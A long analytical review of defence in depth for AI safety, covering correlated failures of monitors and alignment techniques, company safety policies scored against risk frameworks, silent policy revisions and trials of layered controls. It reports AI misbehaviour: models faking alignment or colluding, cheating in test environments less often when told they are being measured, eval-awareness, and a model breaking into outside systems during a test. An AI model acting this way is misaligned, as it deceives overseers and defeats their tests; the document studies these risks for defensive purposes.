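Researchers found correlated failures in software long before language models existed. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers worked separately from one specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two newer studies of AI-written programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents and 23 models, and again found substantial common failures. Nogueira and colleagues had five AI-written programs vote on each answer, which improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

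Models from competing companies also make similar mistakes on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Possible explanations include overlapping training data and similar architectures and fine-tuning.

The overlap may be growing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that their mistakes became more alike as capability rose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Those models are now old, and models that make the same mistakes on exam questions may not miss the same dangerous actions. But if the pattern holds for safeguards, a developer that upgrades all its monitors could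 lower each one's miss rate but raise β.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai look at an earlier stage, the methods developers use or might use to make a model safe in the first place. They take seven techniques and ask which of seven conditions could defeat each one:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer.
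- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for AI helpers, whose combined work then trains a stronger system.
- Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
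- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't act on goals.

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| The model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | 6 | Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 5 | Representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| The model pretends to be aligned from early in training | 5 | Debate, Scientist AI |
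| AI systems collude | 4 | Human feedback, representation engineering; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | Representation engineering, iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Judging a task is no easier than doing it | 4 | The same three |
| Developers won't accept the cost | 2 (iterated amplification, Scientist AI) | The other five, though unclear for debate |

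Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer that used all three would have fewer independent layers than it seemed to, since a model that only pretended to be aligned might get past all three.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Representation engineering resists four of the five conditions that defeat debate. Debate resists a model that pretends to be aligned from early on, which is one of the two conditions that defeat representation engineering. Only dangerous generalisation clearly defeats both. However, Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system, and it is uncertain whether the two techniques can be combined.

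Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory, and it includes no failure rates. Two techniques that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail in the same cases. The analysis leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which many developers would use as the next layers. The method still has an advantage over β because it identifies the conditions that someone would have to investigate.

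### One company's incentives

Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, which is usually mainly performance. In their analysis, the three techniques with the most overlap have a low safety tax because they fit the standard way of training models. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI, which differ most from standard training, would require a company to give up a lot of performance or use a lot of human labour. A company that chooses safeguards for their low safety tax may therefore unintentionally choose ones that tend to fail together.

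Incentives can also weaken layers that are technically unrelated. A company that is late with a release might shorten its red-team exercise, loosen a filter that annoys customers and put off hiring people to review alerts. The same managers make all three decisions under the same pressure. A reviewer whom the company can't overrule might fix this, but another filter wouldn't.

Some layers can sit outside the AI company. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends considering several independent layers, including controls beyond the AI model, such as those on laboratory equipment and reagents. A supplier's check on who is buying a dangerous reagent doesn't depend on the AI company's budget or its model's refusals. But according to the report, defence in depth is unlikely to be sufficient on its own.

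### Models that behave differently in tests

A developer uses test results to decide how strong its other safeguards need to be. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the developer may monitor it too lightly, give it too much access and release it too widely, all because of one error. In the second edition of the same international report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

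*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat in a test environment. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

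Evaluations can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its performance in opposite directions. This error is less worrying than one that makes a model look too safe, but in both cases the developer would base its other layers on an inaccurate result.

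*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so developers can't rely on monitoring after release to make up for weak tests.

### Do the probabilities mislead?

Many safety engineers object to putting failure rates on software. A pump wears out at random, but a program with a flaw fails every time it receives the input that triggers it. On this view, a measured miss rate of 10% reflects the mix of attempts in the test more than the safeguard, and an attacker can choose a different mix. IEC 61508 has engineers calculate rates for random hardware failures, but it treats software failures as systematic and controls them mainly through requirements for how people design and test software.

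Yang's results give this objection some support. The same rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of the sets and 52.9% in the third, with no attacker involved. Multiplying either figure by a judge's miss rate would give a precise combined miss rate that might be wrong by a factor of eight or more for the next set.

Others reply that a rough estimate is still useful for comparing designs. Yang's measurements show that adding rules to a set of AI judges helps more than adding another judge, and a developer can act on that without trusting any particular miss rate. The beta-factor model supports similar comparisons. With three layers that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.59% if β is 5% and 5.0% if β is 50%, so it can't be estimated well without knowing β. But for any β in that range, a fourth similar layer would remove at most about 13% of the remaining misses, compared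 with 90% if the layers were independent.

The comparison is therefore much more reliable than the estimate. A developer can reasonably use such a model to choose between a fourth filter and a different kind of safeguard, but shouldn't use it to tell the public that only one attack in a thousand will succeed.

### What NIST and ISO require

The main frameworks ask for very little independence between safeguards. None of the CSF's 106 outcomes requires it. The AI RMF mentions independent assessors under Measure 1.3, but this concerns the people who check a system. NIST's control catalogue has more to offer, in addition to its enhancement on independent content filters:

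- PL-8(2) requires an organisation to get specified controls from different suppliers.
- SC-29 calls for diverse technologies in specified parts of a system.
- CP-7(1) calls for a backup processing site far enough from the main one that the same threats are less likely to affect both.

Of these three, only CP-7(1) is in the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems, the starting point for NIST's planned AI overlays. The other two will apply only if an organisation chooses them or NIST adds them to the overlays. PL-8(2) might achieve little if the suppliers all sell language models.

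Neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation's controls to be independent, so a company could pass its audit with three filters that all run on one model. The closest thing to such a requirement is in IEC 31010, a companion standard on risk assessment techniques. It describes layers of protection analysis, a method from the process industries in which a safeguard counts as a layer only if it works independently of the other layers and of whatever started the accident. If that rule were applied to AI, many lists of five or six safeguards would probably count as only two or three layers.

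### Measuring the overlap

Ordinary logs rarely show whether safeguards fail together. When the first filter blocks a request, the request never reaches the second, so the logs don't record whether the second would have missed it. The developer has to run every layer on the same test cases, record each layer's result separately, and compare the rate at which all layers miss the same case with the product of their individual miss rates, which is the rate expected if they fail independently. The developer should also repeat the comparison separately for easy and hard cases to see how much of the overlap comes from difficulty.

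An evaluation also needs to measure what each layer adds to the rest. Yang added rules for cloud services that cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. In a test of the rule layer alone, they would have looked like a clear improvement.

Two details of record-keeping changed Yang's conclusions. The first was how to count referrals to a human, which one judge made often. Its miss rate was 1.4% when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they didn't, and the choice reversed five findings. If several layers refer cases to the same small team, tired reviewers could also make those layers fail together. The second detail was the model version. One vendor supplied a different version from the one Yang had requested in 50 of 112 batches. If a developer uses one vendor's model in several safeguards, an unannounced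 update could change them all.

A developer would need about 3,000 dangerous test cases with no joint misses to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1%. Yang had 560 cases, and all five gates missed two of them. Even that result would apply only to attempts like those in the test, so the developer also needs a red team that attacks the whole set of safeguards and adapts as it goes. This is why the red team in the earlier hospital example faced all the safeguards at once.

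Finally, the developer can compare tests with real use. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, which should show when its evaluations stop predicting how its agents behave. For physical and organisational causes, it may be enough for staff to switch off one shared component, such as the login system or the logging service, and see which safeguards stop working.

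## Company safety policies compared with the frameworks

Outsiders can rarely test a developer's safeguards, so they mostly judge a company by its written commitments. Researchers have used risk-management frameworks to identify what those commitments leave out.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and colleagues used them to try out their functional and lifecycle approaches. They matched each commitment to subcategories of the AI RMF and then to a phase of the AI lifecycle, and looked for subcategories and phases that no commitment addressed.

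| Commitment | AI RMF categories | Lifecycle phase |
|---|---|---|
| Test security before release, inside and outside the company | Govern 2; Map 2 and 4; Measure 1 and 2 | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
| Share information on safety practices and on attempts to get round safeguards | Govern 4 and 5 | Several |
| Protect model weights from thieves and insiders | None | Several |
| Let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities | Measure 3 | Operate and monitor |
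| Develop ways to identify AI-generated content | Govern 4; Measure 2; Manage 3 | Evaluate, iterate and mitigate |
| Publish capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Govern 4; Map 2 and 3 | Staged deployment |
| Research risks to society | Govern 4; Map 4 and 5 | Plan scope and design architecture |

The commitments covered most of Map and Measure but very little of Manage, the function under which an organisation acts on its findings. The companies promised a lot of testing without saying what result would stop a release. Ee and colleagues wanted future commitments, or regulation, to fill three gaps:

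- governance, including clear risk processes, staff with the power to carry them out, and leaders who answer for the results (Govern 1 to 3)
- review before deployment, with go/no-go decisions that depend on risk assessments (Manage 1 and 2)
- monitoring and incident response after deployment (Manage 4)

In the lifecycle comparison, most of the commitments concerned the later phases. None was specific to data collection or training, where Ee and colleagues wanted developers to do more.

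The comparison was rough because a category counted as covered if a commitment matched any one of its subcategories, and the White House text was short and not meant to be comprehensive. Ee and colleagues checked only the breadth of the commitments, not whether several independent safeguards supported each one, because they thought the field was too young for that standard.

### Twelve policies and 65 criteria

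At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies went further and pledged to publish safety policies for their most capable models. Twelve did, but six other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. The policies rely heavily on capability thresholds, and companies promise to add safeguards or stop if a model crosses one. In principle, this links test results to decisions, which the 2023 commitments did not do.

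Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at SaferAI, first published their scores for the twelve policies in December 2025. They took their 65 criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues and grouped them under four equally weighted dimensions. They scored each policy on every criterion, giving 780 scores in all. The possible scores are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, where 0% means the policy doesn't mention the subject. A policy scores lower if it says "we may consider" a measure than if it says "we will" take it.

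One researcher scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies. For each score, they published their reasoning, any relevant quotations and a suggestion for improvement, which came to over 100,000 words in total.

#### One criterion scored

Criterion 2.1.1.1 covers whether the policy states the maximum risk the company will accept in each risk area. The company can state this limit in words, for example as a scenario.

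| Company | Score | What the policy offers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | A list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
| xAI | 50% | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage; nothing for loss of control |
| Amazon | 25% | Only an implied limit, in its thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with no definition of either term |

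Meta scored 10% and 0% on two related criteria that also require probabilities, so its overall score for setting a risk tolerance was only 22%. This was still the highest of the twelve.

Criterion 2.1.1.1 makes up only about 2.3% of a company's total score after weighting, but a single judgement on it can change the ranking. A stricter reader might give Meta 25%, the same as Amazon, because Meta's list names outcomes without saying how much risk of them is acceptable. Meta's total would then fall by about 1.2 points, which is more than its published lead over Google DeepMind.

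### What the policies lack

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating them | Treating them | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
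| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that matches the best-scoring company on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices their competitors already use.

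Companies could gain the most from copying one another in governance. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a formal risk committee of managers, OpenAI has a board committee that can review safety decisions, and Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy, but no company has all three. Banks and nuclear operators have long had such arrangements, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies simply haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice reaches only 39%, perhaps because nobody has developed the methods yet. Ziosi and colleagues similarly found that a lack of scientific consensus caused more of the problems in analysis than in planning.

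Three items were weak almost everywhere:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk that aren't already on their lists, and the other three scored 10% or less. An earlier version of OpenAI's policy had a workstream for this, which the company later dropped.
- **Risk tolerance.** Policies tend to use words such as "severe" without saying what would count.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for mitigations was 6%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do. OpenAI did best, at 30%, partly because it lists properties that a safe model should have, though it doesn't say how to measure them.

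The results also show how the three gaps from 2023 have changed. Ten of the twelve companies now score 50% or more for go/no-go procedures, so review before deployment has improved. Commitments to halt work when safeguards fall short are weaker. No company scored above 50% on these, and xAI's policy says only that it "may" shut a system down. Governance is still weak in most policies, and nine companies scored 10% or less on monitoring for new risks after release.

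### How much the scores can show

The scores measure what companies write in their policies, which may differ from what they do. xAI's policy promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Another company might do careful safety work but write little about it. Stelling and colleagues accept this limit but argue that the public needs commitments it can check. They also score whether a policy describes a process, but can't assess how good the process is. A company could earn points for a clear capability threshold even if it is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

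On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than the five developers with the most capable models. Those five may be able to learn from the other companies, or the other companies may make ambitious promises more readily because they are less likely to have to keep them soon.

Three of the six researchers, including Campos, also wrote the framework behind the criteria, so a company that manages risk well by some other method could lose marks. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and because they published every score and weight, anyone can test how much the ranking depends on their choices. If governance didn't count, for example, OpenAI would lead with about 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would drop to fifth. Scores would still be low overall, with no company getting much above a third of the marks.

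*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a different method, which might catch some of what this one misses. It grades policies from A to F on seven criteria, including whether a policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it and how likely the company is to follow it. Graders could answer a survey, revise their grades after a workshop, or carry out an audit with access to confidential information and staff. However, the rubric relies even more on judgement and gives a company less specific advice on what to fix. An audit would be a better test of what the company does in practice, but it needs the company's cooperation, whereas anyone can check a published score against a published policy.

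### The policies keep changing

Anthropic's 34% score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. At least four of the other companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) have also issued newer versions than the ones scored.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve safety policy revisions by seven companies. The revisions changed what companies had to do under about 300 commitments, and 75% of those changes weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments.

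Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. xAI gave no account of its revisions. In the other eight cases, the reader would miss 64% of the changes, or 30% if a mention of the general subject counts. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. For instance, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, giving twice the pace of 2020–2024 as an example. In the next version, the company compared the pace only with "historical rates", and it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

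These percentages are less certain than they look, because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully announced a change or only hinted at it, but they agreed much more on whether commitments had become weaker. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened commitments as weakening, but the share is still 70% without them.

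Anthropic published a long explanation of its February revision, which Stelling and colleagues cite as evidence that companies can be more open about such changes. But Zhu found that the revision weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26, and that someone who read only the explanation would miss 58 of these 86 changes. The two assessments are compatible, because a company can explain its reasons well without listing what it changed.

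The explanation is also the closest thing to a company's reply to this kind of scoring. It included an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with fewer safeguards. Some policies already allow for this. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent ones. Such a clause is understandable for one company, but if several have one, the least careful developer can set the standard for the rest.

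The closest thing to a 2026 rescoring is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic again came first, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These rankings can't show whether the companies' policies improved, because the index grades much more than policies. For example, Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, while an earlier edition of the index placed Google DeepMind above Meta, mainly because it gave credit for things such as safety research. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, some of the newer policies make a company's response depend on how its competitors behave.

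### Alignment with international standards

Bengio and colleagues concluded in a February 2026 report that company policies "do not fully align with international risk management standards". They don't explain the differences in detail, but they note that the policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Their conclusion isn't fully independent of the scoring study, since Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led one of the report's chapters and co-wrote the study.

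The policies follow the standards in outline. Alaga and colleagues found that they usually have four parts (identification, assessment, mitigation and governance) and pointed out that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain the same four. The main difference is that most company policies lack the clear risk criterion that the ISO process depends on. However, ISO 31000 allows an organisation to analyse risk in words, so a policy could probably satisfy it and still score badly on the criteria from Stelling and colleagues that require probabilities.

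Bengio and colleagues also found little outside checking of whether companies keep to their policies, and no standardised external audits. They cite a study that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. They thought it was too early to tell what difference the new laws would make.

### Legal duties and outside auditors

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy that also covers internal use of their models. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If it breaks its own policy, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as one. The law could therefore encourage companies to make fewer and vaguer commitments, which would reduce their legal risk but make the policies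 less useful to everyone else.

Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to give their safety policies to the AI Office, review them at least every twelve months, record how and why they have changed, and send each update to the Office within five business days. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the underlying duties in the AI Act.

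Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to list every commitment it has changed. Zhu found no sign that revisions became more transparent after SB 53 took effect, but three revisions before that date and five after it are too few to reveal much about the law's effect. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Companies could easily show the changes by publishing a marked-up copy of the old text, as Anthropic already does for most of its revisions.

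Outside auditors could check whether a company follows its policy, but most of the twelve companies had promised little external auditing when Stelling and colleagues scored them. Seven scored 10% or less for external audit, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42 scored highest, at 90%, because it promised a yearly external audit of whether it follows its policy. Anthropic scored 75%, but its policy limited the annual review to whether the company had followed its procedures, and excluded whether the results were safe. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Audits on these terms may show the public that a company followed its policy, but not whether the policy was strict enough or whether its safeguards work.

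## Trials of layered control sets

Researchers have tested several sets of controls for AI, but the trials differ a lot in how much they can show. The evidence is weakest when a trial only reviews documents, stronger when it tests real systems, and strongest when it measures real harm.

| Type of evidence | What the researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Match the controls to a list of risks or to another framework | The controls have no obvious gaps on paper |
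| Expert review | Ask specialists to judge the controls, often on invented cases | Specialists find them sensible and apply them consistently |
| Application to an existing model | Rate or test a real model | The method works on a real system |
| Use inside an organisation | Have staff follow the controls in their normal work | The controls are practical |
| Measured fall in harm | Compare the harm with and without the controls | The controls make people safer |

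No trial has reached the last level. A higher level doesn't guarantee a better study, since a developer can learn more from a careful mapping than from a careless experiment.

### Mapping one document to another

The Layered Accountability Architecture Framework (LAAF) is based on mapping safeguards to existing laws, standards and security risks. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) searched five databases, found 4,512 records and kept 122 studies, which they read alongside 12 laws and standards. They then arranged the safeguards in four layers: the model and its origins, the application built around it, human review, and governance with a route to redress. They matched each layer to the EU AI Act, the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and a list of ten security risks for language models from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

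In Chaturvedi and colleagues' example, a doctor asks a model to summarise a patient's options for blood-thinning drugs. The application grounds the answer in medical guidelines, a named clinician overrides a sentence that the guidelines don't support, and the hospital logs the override for a later audit. Nobody has tried this in a hospital. Chaturvedi and colleagues call LAAF a synthesis and don't claim that it works. LAAF assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it doesn't cover agents.

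In their review, Chaturvedi and colleagues compared LAAF with fourteen other instruments, including the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none of the fourteen reported empirical validation in deployment. They also found that the evidence is weaker for safeguards further from the model. Logging and document retrieval are standard in working products, while researchers have mostly tested human oversight in simulations. Companies' legal duties are most specific for human oversight and monitoring after release, where the evidence is thinnest. Even the technical safeguards tend to get easy tests, such as a fixed library of attacks instead of an attacker who adapts.

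Mappings also go out of date. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems began to apply, although the EU had postponed them in July.

### Expert review with invented cases

*Adapting Cybersecurity Governance Frameworks to Manage Risks in Generative AI Systems* (Jakobs, Haufe and colleagues) combines safeguards for generative AI with controls from the CSF and ISO/IEC 27001. Its Minimal AI Information Security Control Set addresses prompt injection, data leakage, adversarial manipulation and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs.

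Jakobs and colleagues assessed their control set on scenarios in healthcare and financial technology. Continuous monitoring and incident response were critical in both. Healthcare also needed ethical guardrails and privacy protection, while financial technology needed detection of adversarial inputs and secure programming interfaces. This supports having a common core of controls with additions for each sector, as NIST's profiles do. Jakobs and colleagues conclude that the control set improves preparedness, compliance and resilience, but their abstract includes no sample sizes or measurements. Scenarios can show that a hospital would need a privacy control, but not that the control would reduce data leaks.

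*AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Washington, turns principles from the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 into 30 controls that an auditor can check. A language model reads the evidence a company submits and scores each control from 0 (nothing exists) to 5 (the company can show improvement over time).

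Bhaladhare also found a gap in the AI RMF while mapping it to the OWASP list. It has no dedicated subcategory for three of the ten risks:

- attackers extracting a system's hidden instructions
- weaknesses in the databases that a model searches for information
- uncontrolled use of computing resources

The thesis fills each gap by combining two existing subcategories into a new control.

#### How well the scores held up

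To test the tool, Bhaladhare invented three organisations and wrote policies, risk registers and test reports for each. A compliance professional and a graduate student with experience of academic security audits scored the same 90 cases without seeing the tool's scores.

| Invented system | Intended maturity | Tool's average score | Assessors' average score | Tool's average as a percentage of 5 | Compliance score reported |
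|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Low | 0.80 | 0.98 | 16% | 23% |
| Internal helpdesk | Moderate | 2.20 | 2.17 | 44% | 33% |
| Bank's financial adviser | High | 4.03 | 3.90 | 81% | 71% |

The reported percentages don't match the averages. For the chatbot and the bank, they match a second set of scores elsewhere in the thesis, but for the helpdesk both sets give 44%. Bhaladhare also reports that 29 of the bank's controls scored 4 and one scored 5, yet describes three of them as scoring 1. The ranking is the same whichever figures are right, so the tool can probably distinguish a well-documented organisation from a badly documented one, but the exact scores are much less reliable.

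The two assessors gave the same score in 65 cases (72.2%). The tool came within half a point of their average in 73 cases (81.1%), which Bhaladhare considers strong for a first-pass assessment. But the tool's test was easier to pass, because if the assessors gave 3 and 4, the tool could give either score and still be within half a point of their average. Both assessors also knew Bhaladhare, and some of the agreement may come from their having seen the expected score range for each control.

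For two controls, the first company described a practice but provided no document, and the tool gave it a 1 where both assessors gave a 3. Seven controls across the three cases scored too low because the person running the session didn't upload the right file. Bhaladhare also warns of the opposite error, in which a company with many vague policies gets more credit than it deserves.

All of this tests the audit tool, not the controls, so it is still unclear whether a company that scores 71% suffers fewer attacks than one that scores 23%. Bhaladhare's collaborator, Harsh Jannawar, has built automated attacks based on the same OWASP list. Running them against real systems with high and low scores would be a good next step, because the invented organisations have no systems to attack.

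### Trials on released models

In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2023), Barrett, Newman and colleagues at Berkeley applied their nine high-priority steps to GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated each developer's fulfillment of each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear if they couldn't find enough information. They used only public sources and made the ratings after the models were finished.

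This exercise tests whether the steps are specific enough for an outsider to rate a company against them. It can't show whether a developer that followed the steps from the start would have built a safer model. A company that tested thoroughly in private might also get a worse rating than one that tested less but published its work. Ratings of company safety policies have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer models for their 2025 version.

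Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the models directly, which gives stronger evidence of what they can do. In the first round, in July 2025, no model crossed the yellow (early-warning) line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models also stayed below that line, in the green zone, for self-replication and for deception and scheming, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

Results like these soon go out of date. By January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test. This doesn't contradict the Laboratory's first-round findings, which predate that model, but a developer couldn't have used the 2025 zones to set safeguards for 2026 models.

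For the February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues made the cyberattack scenarios more complex and studied how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. They covered five risk areas instead of seven, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. They also proposed and tested mitigations. These tests matter more for layered defence than the zones do, because they measure what safeguards do about the danger from a model, which the zones only describe. They are still laboratory tests, however, and don't show how much harm the mitigations would prevent in ordinary use.

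### An experiment with three layers

In another laboratory study, *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and Li (2025) put safeguards at a model's input, inside the model and at its output, and report before-and-after figures for this layered defence. They used public datasets, attacks written by GPT-4 and anonymised industry data.

| Layer | Safeguard | What they measured | Before | After |
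|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A small language model and fixed rules that filter requests | Jailbreak attempts intercepted | 37% | 89% |
| Model | Training with added noise, to hide individual records | Data leakage rate | 28% | 3.8% |
| Output | A hidden watermark and a compliance check | Watermark's resistance to tampering | 72% | 94.7% |

The performance overhead was fairly low. The input filter added about 5 milliseconds to each request, and the added noise cut the system's throughput by 18%.

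These improvements look large, but each layer addressed a different problem, so they don't show that layering works. The input filter is meant to stop jailbreaks. The noise makes it harder to work out whose records were in the training data. The watermark helps investigators trace a text after the model has produced it, but doesn't prevent a harmful answer. A jailbreak that gets past the filter may therefore face only one other barrier in this table, the compliance check. The experiment mostly tests breadth, and its results can't show how much depth the three layers add. Measuring depth would require running the same attacks against each layer separately and then against all of them together, as Yang did with five gates.

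Zhang and colleagues give one figure for layers working together. They report that the input and model layers intercepted 92% of a certain type of attack, 37 percentage points more than a single layer. But they cite a survey of reasoning in language models for this result, and it doesn't appear among their own experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also don't state in their experiments chapter which model they attacked or how many attacks they ran. The 89% interception rate for the input layer may be a mislabeled F1 score, since they report an F1 of 0.89 for the same filter elsewhere. F1 counts false alarms as well as missed attacks, so it isn't the share of attacks intercepted. A developer could reasonably borrow the design, but would have to measure the benefit again.

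### Use inside an organisation

None of the trials above took place inside a company that was building or running a frontier model. Many companies use parts of these frameworks, and Anthropic, for example, has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but using a framework counts as a trial only if someone records what changed.

A newer framework might lead to such a trial. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is for developers that release their model weights to the public. Five of its eight contributors are from Concordia AI, which also worked on the Shanghai framework, and three are from Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. Z.AI could follow the framework on its next model and publish which decisions changed as a result. Even one such case would show whether the steps are practical under a real release schedule.

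### Whether the original frameworks reduce breaches

The studies that McIntosh and colleagues cite found little evidence that the CSF and ISO/IEC 27001 reduce breaches in ordinary companies. Clear evidence of this would have given more reason to trust the frameworks' adaptations to AI. Its absence doesn't mean that the frameworks fail, since hardly anyone has been able to measure their effect well.

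Government audits offer limited evidence on whether layered controls prevent breaches, because auditors usually check whether an agency has the controls it should have. An agency can improve its audit results and still suffer as many breaches as before.

Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. An insurer knows which customers made claims and which controls they said they had on their application forms. However, applicants may exaggerate their controls, and the data omit losses too small to claim for and any applicants the insurer turned away for having the worst security.

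The more basic difficulty is selection, meaning that companies which adopt a framework differ from those that don't. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, and a certificate has no effect at all on breaches. Half of the companies have large security budgets and a 5% chance of a breach each year. The other half have small budgets and a 15% chance. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second get certified, the numbers come out like this:

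| | Companies with large budgets | Companies with small budgets | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 20 + 15 = 35 | 7% |
| Not certified | 100 | 400 | 5 + 60 = 65 | 13% |

The certificate appears to cut breaches by almost half, although it has no effect. A researcher could correct the error in this example by comparing only companies with similar budgets, but real companies also differ in ways that are harder to record, such as how much their managers care about security.

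Selection can also hide a real benefit. Some companies adopt a framework because they have just had a breach or know they are a target, which makes adopters look worse than they should. A company that improves its monitoring will also notice intrusions it used to miss, so its recorded breaches may rise even if actual breaches fall.

If a government starts to require a certificate for contracts above a certain value, for example, researchers can get round this by comparing companies just above the limit with companies just below it, which probably differ in little else. Even a clear result would apply only partly to frontier AI. A developer could learn something from it about protecting its model's weights, but very little about whether the model will help a customer make a weapon.

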